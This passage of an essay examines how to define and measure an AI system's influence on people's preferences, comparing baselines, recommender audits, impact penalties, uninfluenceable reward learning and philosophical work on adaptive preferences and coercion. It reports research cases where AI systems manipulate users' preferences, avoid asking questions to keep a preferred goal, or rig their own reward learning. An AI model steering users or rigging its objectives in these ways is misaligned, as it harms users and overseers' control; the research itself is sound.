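The contest has no end. Suppose natural Bob scores the first exposure at −x, influenced Bob scores each later one at y, and the AI acts for H steps. Influence wins whenever

(H − 1)·y − x > 10H

For any x that natural Bob picks, some larger y reverses the result, and for any y some larger x reverses it again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the outcome they want. Tired Diana could start the same contest to keep her trainer quiet.

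Accepting only sincere scores would be a difficult remedy to apply because it is hard to say what counts as sincere. If natural Bob honestly dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, −171 may be his sincere score for the first exposure. Carroll and colleagues raise a related difficulty for Pettigrew's weights. Natural Bob's scores may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later, so a separate weight for that later self could count the same concern twice.

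### Why comparing strength of preference is contested

A fixed scale would stop the bidding, but someone has to choose the scale. Suppose we divide both of influenced Bob's scores by ten, so that he rates the content at 10 and inaction at −10. He still prefers the content and would make exactly the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. But over three steps, influence now totals −80 instead of 100, while inaction totals 30. Influence stays 110 points behind however long the AI runs.

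A designer cannot tell from Bob's behaviour which scale is right. In the usual reward-learning formula, a person's scores appear only multiplied by β, a measure of how reliably they choose. Dividing the scores by ten and multiplying β by ten therefore gives the same predicted choices. A designer who fixes β in advance is assuming a scale.

Economists have long argued about this problem as it arises between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded the modern field, as holding that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that a planner ranking outcomes by social welfare may be justified in using more than each person's preference ranking, including welfare measures that can be compared between people.

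Bob's memory of what he used to feel may help him compare two stages of his life, but he is one of the two selves being compared. The designer could ask him whether he would rather be his natural self without the content or his influenced self with it. His natural and influenced selves might answer differently, and the designer would have to decide which answer to use.

A common response is to set the scale by rule. The simplest, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) similarly scales each self's utility by the best and worst alternatives available when a person's present and future selves disagree about when to consume. Under the zero-one rule, three steps of influencing Bob score 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and three steps of inaction score 3. Inaction scores one point more than influence however many steps we count.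 The rule would therefore end the bidding and protect Bob, but it would also leave Diana on her couch.

This rule assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to every self, so someone with a faint preference counts as much as someone with a desperate one. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether anyone can compare utilities between selves, and discusses several rival rules. The choice of rule matters for any objective that adds scores from different selves, but not for initial reward, which uses only one self's scores, or for ParetoUD, which requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by each self's own scores.

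Even a perfect common scale would not enable an objective to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If a reliable instrument measured how strongly each self felt and confirmed the numbers in the table, the two cases would still match.

### What has to come from elsewhere

The argument proves that a designer who wants to treat two matching cases differently needs more than the kind of preference data in this model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the broader assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and the cases of Bob and Diana give one reason to doubt it. The argument doesn't identify what else the designer needs, which could be a fact, such as whether the material Bob saw was true, or a judgement about how he ought to live.

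A designer with only preference data might accept one mistake and try to choose the less serious one. Many people would rather leave Diana on her couch than turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Taken at face value, however, the scores make leaving Diana on her couch the worse mistake. Over three steps, natural Bob rates constant influence 330 points below inaction, while energised Diana rates inaction 600 points below constant nudging. A designer who still thinks converting Bob is worse needs a reason that isn't in Bob's or Diana's scores.

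## Defining how preferences would develop without the AI

The obvious reason to trust natural Bob over influenced Bob is causal. Natural Bob has the preferences he would have had if no AI had been choosing what he saw. If engineers could work out how anyone's preferences would develop without the AI, they could use that as a baseline and attribute every departure from it to the AI. Whether such preferences deserve any authority is a separate question, which arises only if "without the AI" describes a definite situation.

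### Influence as a difference in probabilities

Carroll and colleagues point out that anyone who says an AI influenced a person must specify a baseline for comparison. Their baseline is the inaction policy. They call the probabilities it gives to the possible sequences of preference states the "natural reward evolution", and they count any policy that gives different probabilities as influencing the person. This definition determines whether there is influence, but not how much or in which direction.

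The definition compares probabilities, so it can also miss influence that changes every individual outcome. Suppose a student is equally likely to get either of two teachers, one who would lead her to love law and one who would lead her to love medicine. If an AI always talks her into the other subject, the probability of each is still one half. By this definition the AI hasn't influenced her, although she always ends up wanting a career she would not otherwise have wanted.

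In the model, doing nothing is one of the AI's actions, and the modeler stipulates its effects. Carroll and colleagues concede that the inaction policy is hard to define for real systems, and they advise extra caution where defining it is especially hard. For example, a news feed that did nothing would be a blank page, which no company offers and no user would keep opening.

### Eight stand-ins for the AI's absence

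Researchers and designers have several candidates for the baseline, and each takes something for granted.

| Baseline | What happens on it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| No system | The person never had the product | We can tell what they would have done instead, perhaps with a rival product |
| Silent system | The product is there but does nothing | People don't react to its silence |
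| Previous system | The person keeps using the last version | The last version's own influence needs no counting |
| Chronological feed | The person sees the newest posts from accounts they follow | They chose those accounts without the AI's help |
| Random content | The person sees a random selection | A random selection doesn't push people anywhere |
| Human tutor | A person does the AI's job | We know which person, and how good they are at it |
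| Starting state | The person's preferences stay as they were | They would not have changed on their own |
| Inaction from now on | The AI acts as it did until now, then stops | What it has already changed no longer matters |

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose we measure a user's interest in political content on a scale from 0 to 1. After a year, it would be 0.3 with no app, 0.5 with a chronological feed, 0.7 with last year's recommender and 0.6 with the new one.

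| Baseline | Interest on the baseline | Influence of the new recommender |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Chronological feed | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Last year's recommender | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Three engineers with the same perfect data could report that the new recommender makes this user much more political, slightly more political, or less political. If they were told to minimise influence, the first would try to bring the user down to 0.3, the second down to 0.5, and the third up to 0.7.

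Every causal claim needs a comparison. Doctors can test a new drug against a placebo or against the usual treatment, and the drug has a definite effect relative to each. Similarly, each figure in the table answers a sensible question. The total of +0.3 consists of +0.2 for having the app with a chronological feed, +0.2 for last year's ranking and −0.1 for the update. A parent deciding whether to allow the app needs the total, while a team deciding whether to release the update needs the −0.1. But an AI that penalises influence has to penalise a particular number, and the data don't determine which.

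Comparing each version with the previous one also allows influence to build up. If a company lets each release raise a user's political interest by at most 0.1 over the previous release, seven releases can raise it from 0.3 to 1.0 without breaking the rule.

The no-system baseline avoids this, and researchers can sometimes measure it. In a randomised study that Kanwal and Tran cite, researchers removed people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But their friends presumably still had Facebook. Such an experiment measures what happens when one person goes without the app, which may differ a good deal from life in a society without it.

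### Audits against a chronological feed

Researchers who study social media often use the chronological feed as their baseline, partly because platforms can supply one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises one of the largest such studies, in which Huszár and colleagues (2022) worked with Twitter's own team and randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. They found that the ranking algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Milli and colleagues later collected the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds for the same users, which allows a direct comparison.

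Huszár and colleagues also introduced the amplification ratio, which compares how likely people are to see a set of posts in the ranked feed and in the chronological one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies a version of it to X (formerly Twitter), where users can switch between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. If political posts made up 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the chronological feed, the amplification would be +50%, and equal shares would give 0%. The audit also calculates the ratio separately for accounts with different political leanings, since an algorithm might amplify whatever each user already agrees with.

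A chronological feed has biases of its own. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models it as random exposure to only the accounts a user follows, in proportion to how much each account posts, so prolific accounts dominate. The researchers could not observe who followed whom, so they counted a user as following any account the user had engaged with in the preceding period. If a recommender introduced the user to some of those accounts, the baseline already includes the influence it is meant to exclude.

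*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. Half of these accounts chose whom to follow by a fixed rule. Twice a day, a program looked at the 200 most recent retweets by the accounts they already followed and picked six of the retweeted users at random to follow. This allowed the researchers to study the effect of whom an account follows separately from the feedback loop between recommendations and users' reactions. However, real people who had never used a recommender might have chosen differently from the program.

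These audits mostly measure what people see, not what they come to want. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a study in which showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts did not measurably change their attitudes. An amplification of +50% could therefore occur without any influence on preferences. To find influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to track people's preferences under both feeds. They can do this in experiments like the one that moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election, but only for changes that appear before the study ends.

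### Random content in a simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate a recommender's influence on users' preferences before a company releases it, using records of what users saw and chose. Ideally, they would compare users' preferences under the recommender with those of a user who had direct access to all content and could take it all in. No such user exists, so they substituted a recommender that shows random items and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They also used the user's initial preferences as a second, cruder baseline.

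The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences they represented as directions on a circle. The preferences started near 130°, and users gradually adopted whichever ones they expected to bring them more enjoyable content. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80° and 270°, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards those points. They then trained a model on simulated histories of ten steps each to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender.

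To discourage unwanted shifts, they trained recommenders to maximise the sum of three scores for each item a user chose:

r(u_t) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(u_t^rnd)

Here r(u_t) is the item's value by the user's current preferences, r(u₀) is its value by their initial preferences, and r(u_t^rnd) is its value by the preferences they would have had with random content. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two scores, the baselines, count. In the experiments, all three scores counted equally. The table gives average totals when the researchers used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change.

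| Whose preferences score the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, what they chose there had slightly negative value. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and greatly raised the other two scores. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the true rules, which no company would have.

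The penalised recommenders did well on the measures their training rewarded, so engineers might be able to keep a recommender close to a baseline they have picked. The experiment can't show that they picked the right one. Even in the simulation, random content was not neutral, because users who saw it drifted towards the attractive point opposite the one the ordinary recommenders favoured. That drift counts as natural if the baseline is random content, but as a departure if it is users' initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues included both baselines, which they called "hedging our bets". The choice of weights then determines how much a user's natural drift counts.

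### Scoring actions as if nobody had changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a baseline to take away the AI's reason for changing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective gives an AI credit only for effects that don't run through the delicate part. It works in three steps:

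1. The designer chooses a default way of behaving to stand in for the AI's absence.
2. A model predicts how the delicate part would develop under that default.
3. The AI scores each of its options as if the delicate part had developed in that way, whatever the option would really do to it.

In the smallest example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push the person into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them in and collects 10. The path-specific robot scores its options as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it may respond to changes in the delicate part of the environment (here, the person's position) but has no reason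 to cause them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate. They compared three baselines: random recommendations, a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and preferences frozen at the start. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and random recommendations did slightly better than the other two.

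The choice of baseline may matter more than this suggests, because preferences in that simulation changed slowly, which probably kept the three baselines close together. In the example of political interest, the baselines are far apart. An AI that scores its options assuming the user's interest is 0.3 may recommend quite different things from one that assumes 0.7.

Preferences drifted even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it speeds up the drift even without an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They know of no general way to prove this. Their method resembles the natural-shifts objective, under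 which the assistant still made Derek a poet.

Calculating the score also requires a prediction that experiments alone can't supply. An experimenter can show some users different content, but can't let that content change their loyalty to the platform over many steps while their tastes develop as if they had never seen it. The designer therefore has to add assumptions about human psychology.

### Lessons from broken vases

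Researchers had already met the baseline problem in work on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

total reward = task reward − β · d(s, b)

Here, s is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. The faults they describe are very similar to those of baselines for preferences.

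If the baseline is the starting state, a robot may interfere with changes that would have happened anyway. In one simulated world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. An assistant with a similar penalty on changes in preferences would have a reason to stop a teenager growing out of a favourite band.

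Comparing the world with one in which the robot never acts solves this, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it also gives the robot a reason to undo its own good work. Another simulated robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the robot's help the vase would break, so the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Similarly, an app that helps someone give up smoking might revive the craving after earning its reward, because the person would still smoke without the app.

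Krakovna and colleagues preferred a baseline in which the robot acts as it did up to the previous step and then does nothing. This removes the robot's reason for putting the vase back, but designers must also predict delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the robot puts it on a conveyor belt. The baseline is still flawed when doing nothing is disastrous. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The AI therefore gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

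Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping ought to close it before the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot once, for opening the door, and gives it no credit for closing it. The same problem arises with preferences. Suppose a fitness app made a user anxious about her weight last month, and the anxiety would now persist without the app. This month's baseline is an anxious user, so the objective would count calming her as influence, but not leaving her anxious.

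Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows an AI to undo effects when doing so is good and prevents it when doing so is bad. They warn that where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost everything an AI does takes the world far from the baseline. A penalty on that distance then either makes the AI do nothing or is too light to prevent real harm. Small actions may have such effects in people's lives. For example, a restaurant suggestion can lead to a chance meeting, a friendship and a new political outlook, none of which the assistant intended.

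### When silence changes people

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish an AI that does nothing from an AI that nobody ever switched on, and Lindner and colleagues note that an AI can influence its surroundings just by being present. The difference between the two cases may be small for a robot standing idle in a corner, but it is larger for systems that people expect to answer them.

Suppose a hospital installs an AI to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. If it never gives a warning, doctors may come to believe that their prescriptions are safe and check them less carefully than before. Under the inaction policy, this false confidence counts as part of their natural development, so a system that gave accurate warnings and kept the doctors as careful as they were before would count as influencing them.

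The same can happen partway through a relationship with a chatbot. A woman has told a chatbot about every date she went on for a year, and it has always replied warmly. When she mentions a new man, it doesn't reply, and she takes the silence for disapproval and loses interest in him. If the baseline is the chatbot doing nothing from now on, her loss of interest counts as natural, and a reply that left her feelings unchanged would count as an influence.

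Designers could avoid these results by comparing the AI with a world in which nobody ever switched it on. Silence could then count as influence, like anything else the AI does. But the constrained objective permits only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would on the baseline. If even silence changes people, there may be no such policy once the system is running. When the baseline is the inaction policy instead, at least one policy is always permitted, because doing nothing matches the baseline.

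### Learning that the AI cannot steer

Another approach tries to ensure that an AI can't gain by steering what it learns about people's wishes, rather than trying to control how people change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the danger with an AI that is unsure whether it should value baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks which to value, the answer will be cake. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it still gives each value a 50% chance of being the right one, so it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from causing three deaths. It therefore prefers not to ask.

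*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high score will ask the mother. The child is then choosing a goal while appearing to learn one. The paper calls such a learning process "riggable".

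The remedy is an "uninfluenceable" process, in which the right reward function depends only on facts that the AI can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

Here h is the record of what the AI has done and observed, and μ is an environment it might be in. P(μ | h) is the probability of that environment given the record. The rule η gives the probability, in each environment, that R is the right reward function. The AI can learn about μ by asking questions, but nothing it does changes μ or η, so it has no reason to seek one answer over another.

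A weaker condition requires only that the AI cannot shift what it expects to learn on average. A chess example shows why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins instead. The AI is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it can now get the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. For the same reason, the definition of influence doesn't cover the student whom an AI always talks into the other career.

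Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI is told to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned it on, writing a note gains it nothing. More generally, the designer picks a default policy, and the AI pursues whatever the original process would have learned if the AI had followed that policy.

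This was tested in a small simulated world with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and two parents the AI could ask. The default policy was to walk to the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary AI avoided them and went for the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the plan earned −0.1 under the doctor reward function. The AI with the counterfactual process went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent of each other, the ordinary AI asked the father, who was closer, and averaged 2.45, while the counterfactual AI averaged 5.0.

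The second comparison depends on what counts as a correct answer. The mother's answer was correct because the researchers had chosen a default policy that led to her. If the default had led to the father, his answer would have been correct, and asking him would have been the right thing to do. No fact about the simulated world makes either parent the better judge. The designer makes that decision by supplying the rule η. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

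An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't stop an AI from changing people. If an assistant must serve the wishes Derek would have had without it, it can't gain by altering what it learns about those wishes. But if it learns that he would have wanted to be a poet, it would still make him one.

### A baseline that varies with the context

Kanwal and Tran don't look for a single baseline that suits every system. As one of five standards for acceptable influence, they propose a cap on how far an AI may move people's preferences from a baseline policy π₀ that depends on the setting. In some settings π₀ might be minimal intervention, while in education it might be what a human tutor would do. They measure the gap at step t as

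Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

where E[θ_t | π] is the expected preference state under the AI's policy π and d is a measure of distance. The AI must keep every Δ(t) at or below a limit δ_max, and the sum of all the gaps at or below a budget B.

A cap on influence is less strict than a ban, and it would let an AI tutor interest a child in algebra. But whether an AI stays within the cap still depends on the baseline. If the final gap in political interest is limited to 0.2, the new recommender breaks the rule when π₀ is no app, because the gap is 0.3. It passes when π₀ is the chronological feed or last year's recommender, because the gap is 0.1 in both cases. The measure also ignores direction, so making the user slightly more political counts the same as making them slightly less political.

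The formula has two further weaknesses. First, it compares averages, so it shows no gap when an AI is equally likely to push a user's interest from 0.5 up to 0.9 or down to 0.1. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences. Second, the budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If an AI tutor leaves a child 0.1 fonder of algebra than a human tutor would have, and the fondness lasts for 100 steps, that single change uses 10 units of the budget.

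Designers could repair both weaknesses with a better measure of distance and a different way of adding it up, but they would still have to decide which setting they are in, and so which baseline to use. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay on immigration, and after an hour of argument he wants to join a political party. The chatbot has hardly influenced him if the baseline is a good human tutor, who might well have had the same effect, but it has changed his politics if the baseline is minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the sizes of the limit and the budget, and say that such choices reflect normative commitments as well as assumptions about the facts.

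## Whether uninfluenced preferences deserve authority

Even if engineers had settled every question about the baseline and could calculate exactly how anyone's preferences would develop without a given AI, they would still need a reason for the AI to defer to those preferences. Other people would still have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues note that advertisers, political campaigners, teachers, therapists and government agencies all try to change what people want. Poverty, family and luck also shape preferences, without anyone intending it. If a sweet manufacturer's advertisements gave a child a craving for sugar, the craving would be part of the child's natural baseline, and only an AI that helped the child lose it would count as exerting influence.

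### Wanting only what is within reach

Hardship can make people stop wanting what they can't have. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls this adaptive preference formation, after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A planner who counts only satisfied wants sees no harm in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

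Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think their conditions unhealthy, because they had never known any others. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

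Suppose an assistant on a shared phone had told the women what the programme told them. That would have counted as influence, so an objective that kept their preferences on the natural baseline would have forbidden it. The assistant could have helped them write a letter only if the letter didn't leave them dissatisfied with their water.

Nussbaum also reports a survey that the economist Amartya Sen uses to make a similar point. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute asked people near Calcutta to rate their own health. It found that 45.6% of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tend to be particularly short of food and health care. A system that assigned doctors by these answers would send 18 times as many to the widowers as to an equal number of widows. The figures don't show whether the widows felt well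 or had learned not to complain, but in either case their answers were a poor guide to who needed a doctor.

### Sensible and troubling adaptation

Everybody adapts their preferences to their circumstances to some extent. As a child Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks people who give up such ambitions are often better off. Elster is suspicious of preferences formed through a process that the person neither controlled nor noticed, and contrasts them with preferences that people have thought about and endorsed. Nussbaum objects that many sensible adjustments would fail this test. In her view, the village women's case differs from hers because people have a right to decent health but not to an operatic career. That is a judgement about justice, which a psychologist could not reach by studying how the preferences formed.

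Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences more broadly, arguing that a preference can be rational and worth satisfying even if it arose from a lack of options, and that the test should be the person's own appraisal of it. For example, a man who loses the use of his legs may come to prefer swimming to the hillwalking he used to love. If he thinks this over and stands by his new preference, dismissing it as a symptom of his circumstances would be insulting. Critics worry that Nussbaum's approach invites people to dismiss the preferences of disabled people and poor women in this way.

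An appeal to reflection has to specify how much reflection is enough. The village women might have thought carefully about their lives and endorsed them because they knew of no alternative. If reflection requires full information about every alternative, nobody has ever met the standard. An intermediate standard would require someone to tell the women about at least some other ways of living, which an AI confined to the natural baseline is not allowed to do.

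These writers disagree about which adapted preferences deserve respect, but none of their tests depends on whether an AI was present. A preference could therefore fail all of them even on the natural baseline, and one that an AI has influenced a good deal could still pass.

Nussbaum gives some weight to the women being pleased with the changes and not wanting to go back. Influenced Bob wouldn't go back either, so not wanting to go back can't be enough to justify a change. She relies mainly on a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and safe from violence. She responds to the charge that reformers brainwash women partly by saying that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. For example, a village can have a clean tap without anyone being required to drink from it. An assistant that followed this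 advice might still change people's preferences, because hearing about a tap alone can make someone want one.

### Bakers' hours and the common law

American lawyers have argued about a similar baseline in disputes over property and work. In 1895 New York limited bakery employees to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the Supreme Court struck down the limit five to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), holding that it violated liberty of contract.

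The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that the justices' main mistake was to believe that the market, as the common law ordered it, was part of nature, rather than the activism many critics accuse them of. In his view, the market was a legal construct, and the justices wrongly used it as the baseline for judging what the state did. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003) summarises this argument.

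An example of what Sunstein means is a baker who agrees to work fourteen hours a day because he needs the wages to eat. The owner can insist on fourteen hours because property law lets him decide who works in his bakery. The baker can't take a loaf because the same law makes that theft. Courts and legislatures made these rules, and the police enforce them. A limit on hours therefore changes the terms of a bargain that already depended on the state, and a legislature that sets no limit has also made a choice about those terms.

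Scholars dispute whether the justices reasoned this way, and Sunstein later granted that his article wasn't a work of legal history. But the argument about baselines doesn't depend on the history. Someone who accepts that argument can still oppose the limit on hours, but has to show more than that the existing entitlements came first, by arguing that they are good or that legislatures should leave them alone.

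The same is true of the preferences people had before an AI arrived. The parallel is imperfect because a state makes and enforces its property law, whereas the company that builds an assistant didn't leave a village without water. The company therefore has an excuse for taking the villagers' preferences as given, which the state lacks when it takes entitlements as given. The excuse is weaker if the company helped to form the preferences, as it may have if the baseline is its own previous product.

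### The slave owner's proposal

Philosophers who write about coercion have worked out in detail how the choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline to compare with. In a 1969 article, Robert Nozick imagined a man who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he tells the slave he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task.

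Kiener explains in *Coercion* that the proposal is an offer when compared with what normally happens (a statistical baseline) and a threat when compared with what morality requires (a moral baseline). Suppose a beating is worth −10 to the slave and the task −3.

| Baseline | The slave's situation on it | His situation if he refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | Beaten: −10 | −10 | Offer, since refusing leaves him no worse off |
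| What morality requires | Not beaten: 0 | −10 | Threat, since refusing leaves him 10 worse off |

The owner's words, the slave's options and the numbers attached to them are the same in both rows. Most people would say the owner is threatening the slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion adds that the two baselines are especially likely to differ where injustice is entrenched.

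Baselines for preferences can diverge for the same reason. Suppose a girl's family has taught her that study is not for girls, and an AI tutor then interests her in chemistry. The tutor has changed her compared with what would normally have happened. But if we think adults owe children an upbringing that leaves their ambitions open, we might use that upbringing as the baseline. By that standard, her family changed her and the tutor has partly undone the change. Carroll and colleagues use the expected course of events as their baseline, so by their definition the tutor influences her if it teaches her chemistry but not if it keeps quiet.

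Nozick suggested that when the two baselines disagree, we should use the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. This works for the slave, who would rather not be beaten however we describe his situation, but not for the girl, whose answer may depend on when we ask. She may prefer the life her family expects of her before the lessons and the alternative afterwards. We would then have to decide which of her preference states to consult before we could choose the baseline, but we were supposed to use the baseline to make that decision.

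Alan Wertheimer explicitly defines coercion in moral terms. He counts a proposal as a threat if the proposer says he will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and as coercive if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The lecture handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) applies his ideas to a man who agrees to rescue a drowning person for $10,000. His proposal is an offer when compared with what would happen if he walked on. Under the moral test, though, it is a threat if he is morally obliged to attempt the rescue for free, so applying that test requires a view on what we owe to strangers.

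Other philosophers have looked for a baseline that doesn't depend on morality. David Zimmerman compares the situation of the person receiving a proposal with what it would be without special interference from the person making it. Suppose an employer keeps a destitute man on an island by stopping anyone from building boats, and then offers him work for a pittance. The wage is better than starvation, but Zimmerman says the offer coerces the man if he would have been better off without the employer's interference. This test is close to asking what someone's preferences would be without the AI.

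Accounts of this kind have the advantage of allowing for coercion that isn't wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce someone legitimately. But Kiener reports that supporters of such accounts often admit they can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent, and that they may need a value judgement to do so. A neutral definition of influence has the same limitation. Researchers can use it to establish that the tutor influenced the girl, but not that the tutor wronged her.

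### Fruit or cake first

A different objection to the baseline is that an AI can't help influencing people. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein argue that whoever presents a choice has to arrange it, and that the arrangement affects what people choose. In a cafeteria, diners may take more of whatever they see first, and the manager has to put something first. Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose an arrangement that leaves the diners better off, provided they can easily take something else. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems that structure interaction are "never neutral". Carroll and colleagues expect most AI systems that interact with people to affect their preferences, whether or not the designers intend it.

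Critics of nudging accept that some influence is unavoidable, but deny that this justifies deliberate steering. The manager affects what people eat even if she sets out dishes in the order the kitchen finishes them, but she isn't using their habits to get a result. Critics object when she studies those habits and puts fruit first to change what people eat, because she is then substituting her judgement about their lunch for theirs.

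Some nudges may be objectionable for other reasons. Kiener describes a case from El Paso in which researchers fitted mirrors inside shopping trolleys to make shoppers more aware of their weight while they bought food. One philosopher argued that such mirrors could shame obese shoppers enough to be coercive.

A defender of nudging could reply that once the manager knows people eat more cake when it comes first, leaving the order to the kitchen is also a decision, and she can foresee its results. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether foreseeing a result is as serious as aiming at it.

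The answer affects which safeguard a designer should want. The path-specific method of Farquhar and colleagues only removes an AI's reason to aim at a change in people's preferences. That might satisfy a designer who agrees with the critics of nudging, but it would not satisfy one who thinks foreseen effects are as serious as intended ones.

The argument that influence is unavoidable also justifies less than it may seem to. A news app has to put some story at the top, but it doesn't have to learn which order will change each reader most. A cafeteria manager lays out the food the same way for everybody, whereas a recommender can order items differently for each user and reorder them after every click.

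### Where the AI's responsibility ends

Someone can defend the baseline as the limit of what the AI is responsible for, without believing that natural preferences are good or free from other people's influence. On this view, it is bad that the villagers accepted dirty water, but an assistant that found them that way didn't cause it. If the assistant had talked them into accepting dirty water, its makers would be to blame.

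This defence relies partly on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* similarly say that throwing someone overboard would violate her rights, but that it is less clear that refusing an easy rescue would. If the distinction is sound, designers have a stricter duty not to corrupt their users than to improve them. They can fulfil the stricter duty by leaving users' preferences alone, without deciding which changes would be improvements.

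This defence also rests on the fear of concentrated power over people's minds. A teacher who talks a student out of her religion affects one person, and other teachers will pull other students in other directions. If an assistant with 100 million users changed the minds of 1% of them, it would move a million people in the same direction. Whoever controlled the assistant could choose that direction, which is frightening even if their first choice is a good one.

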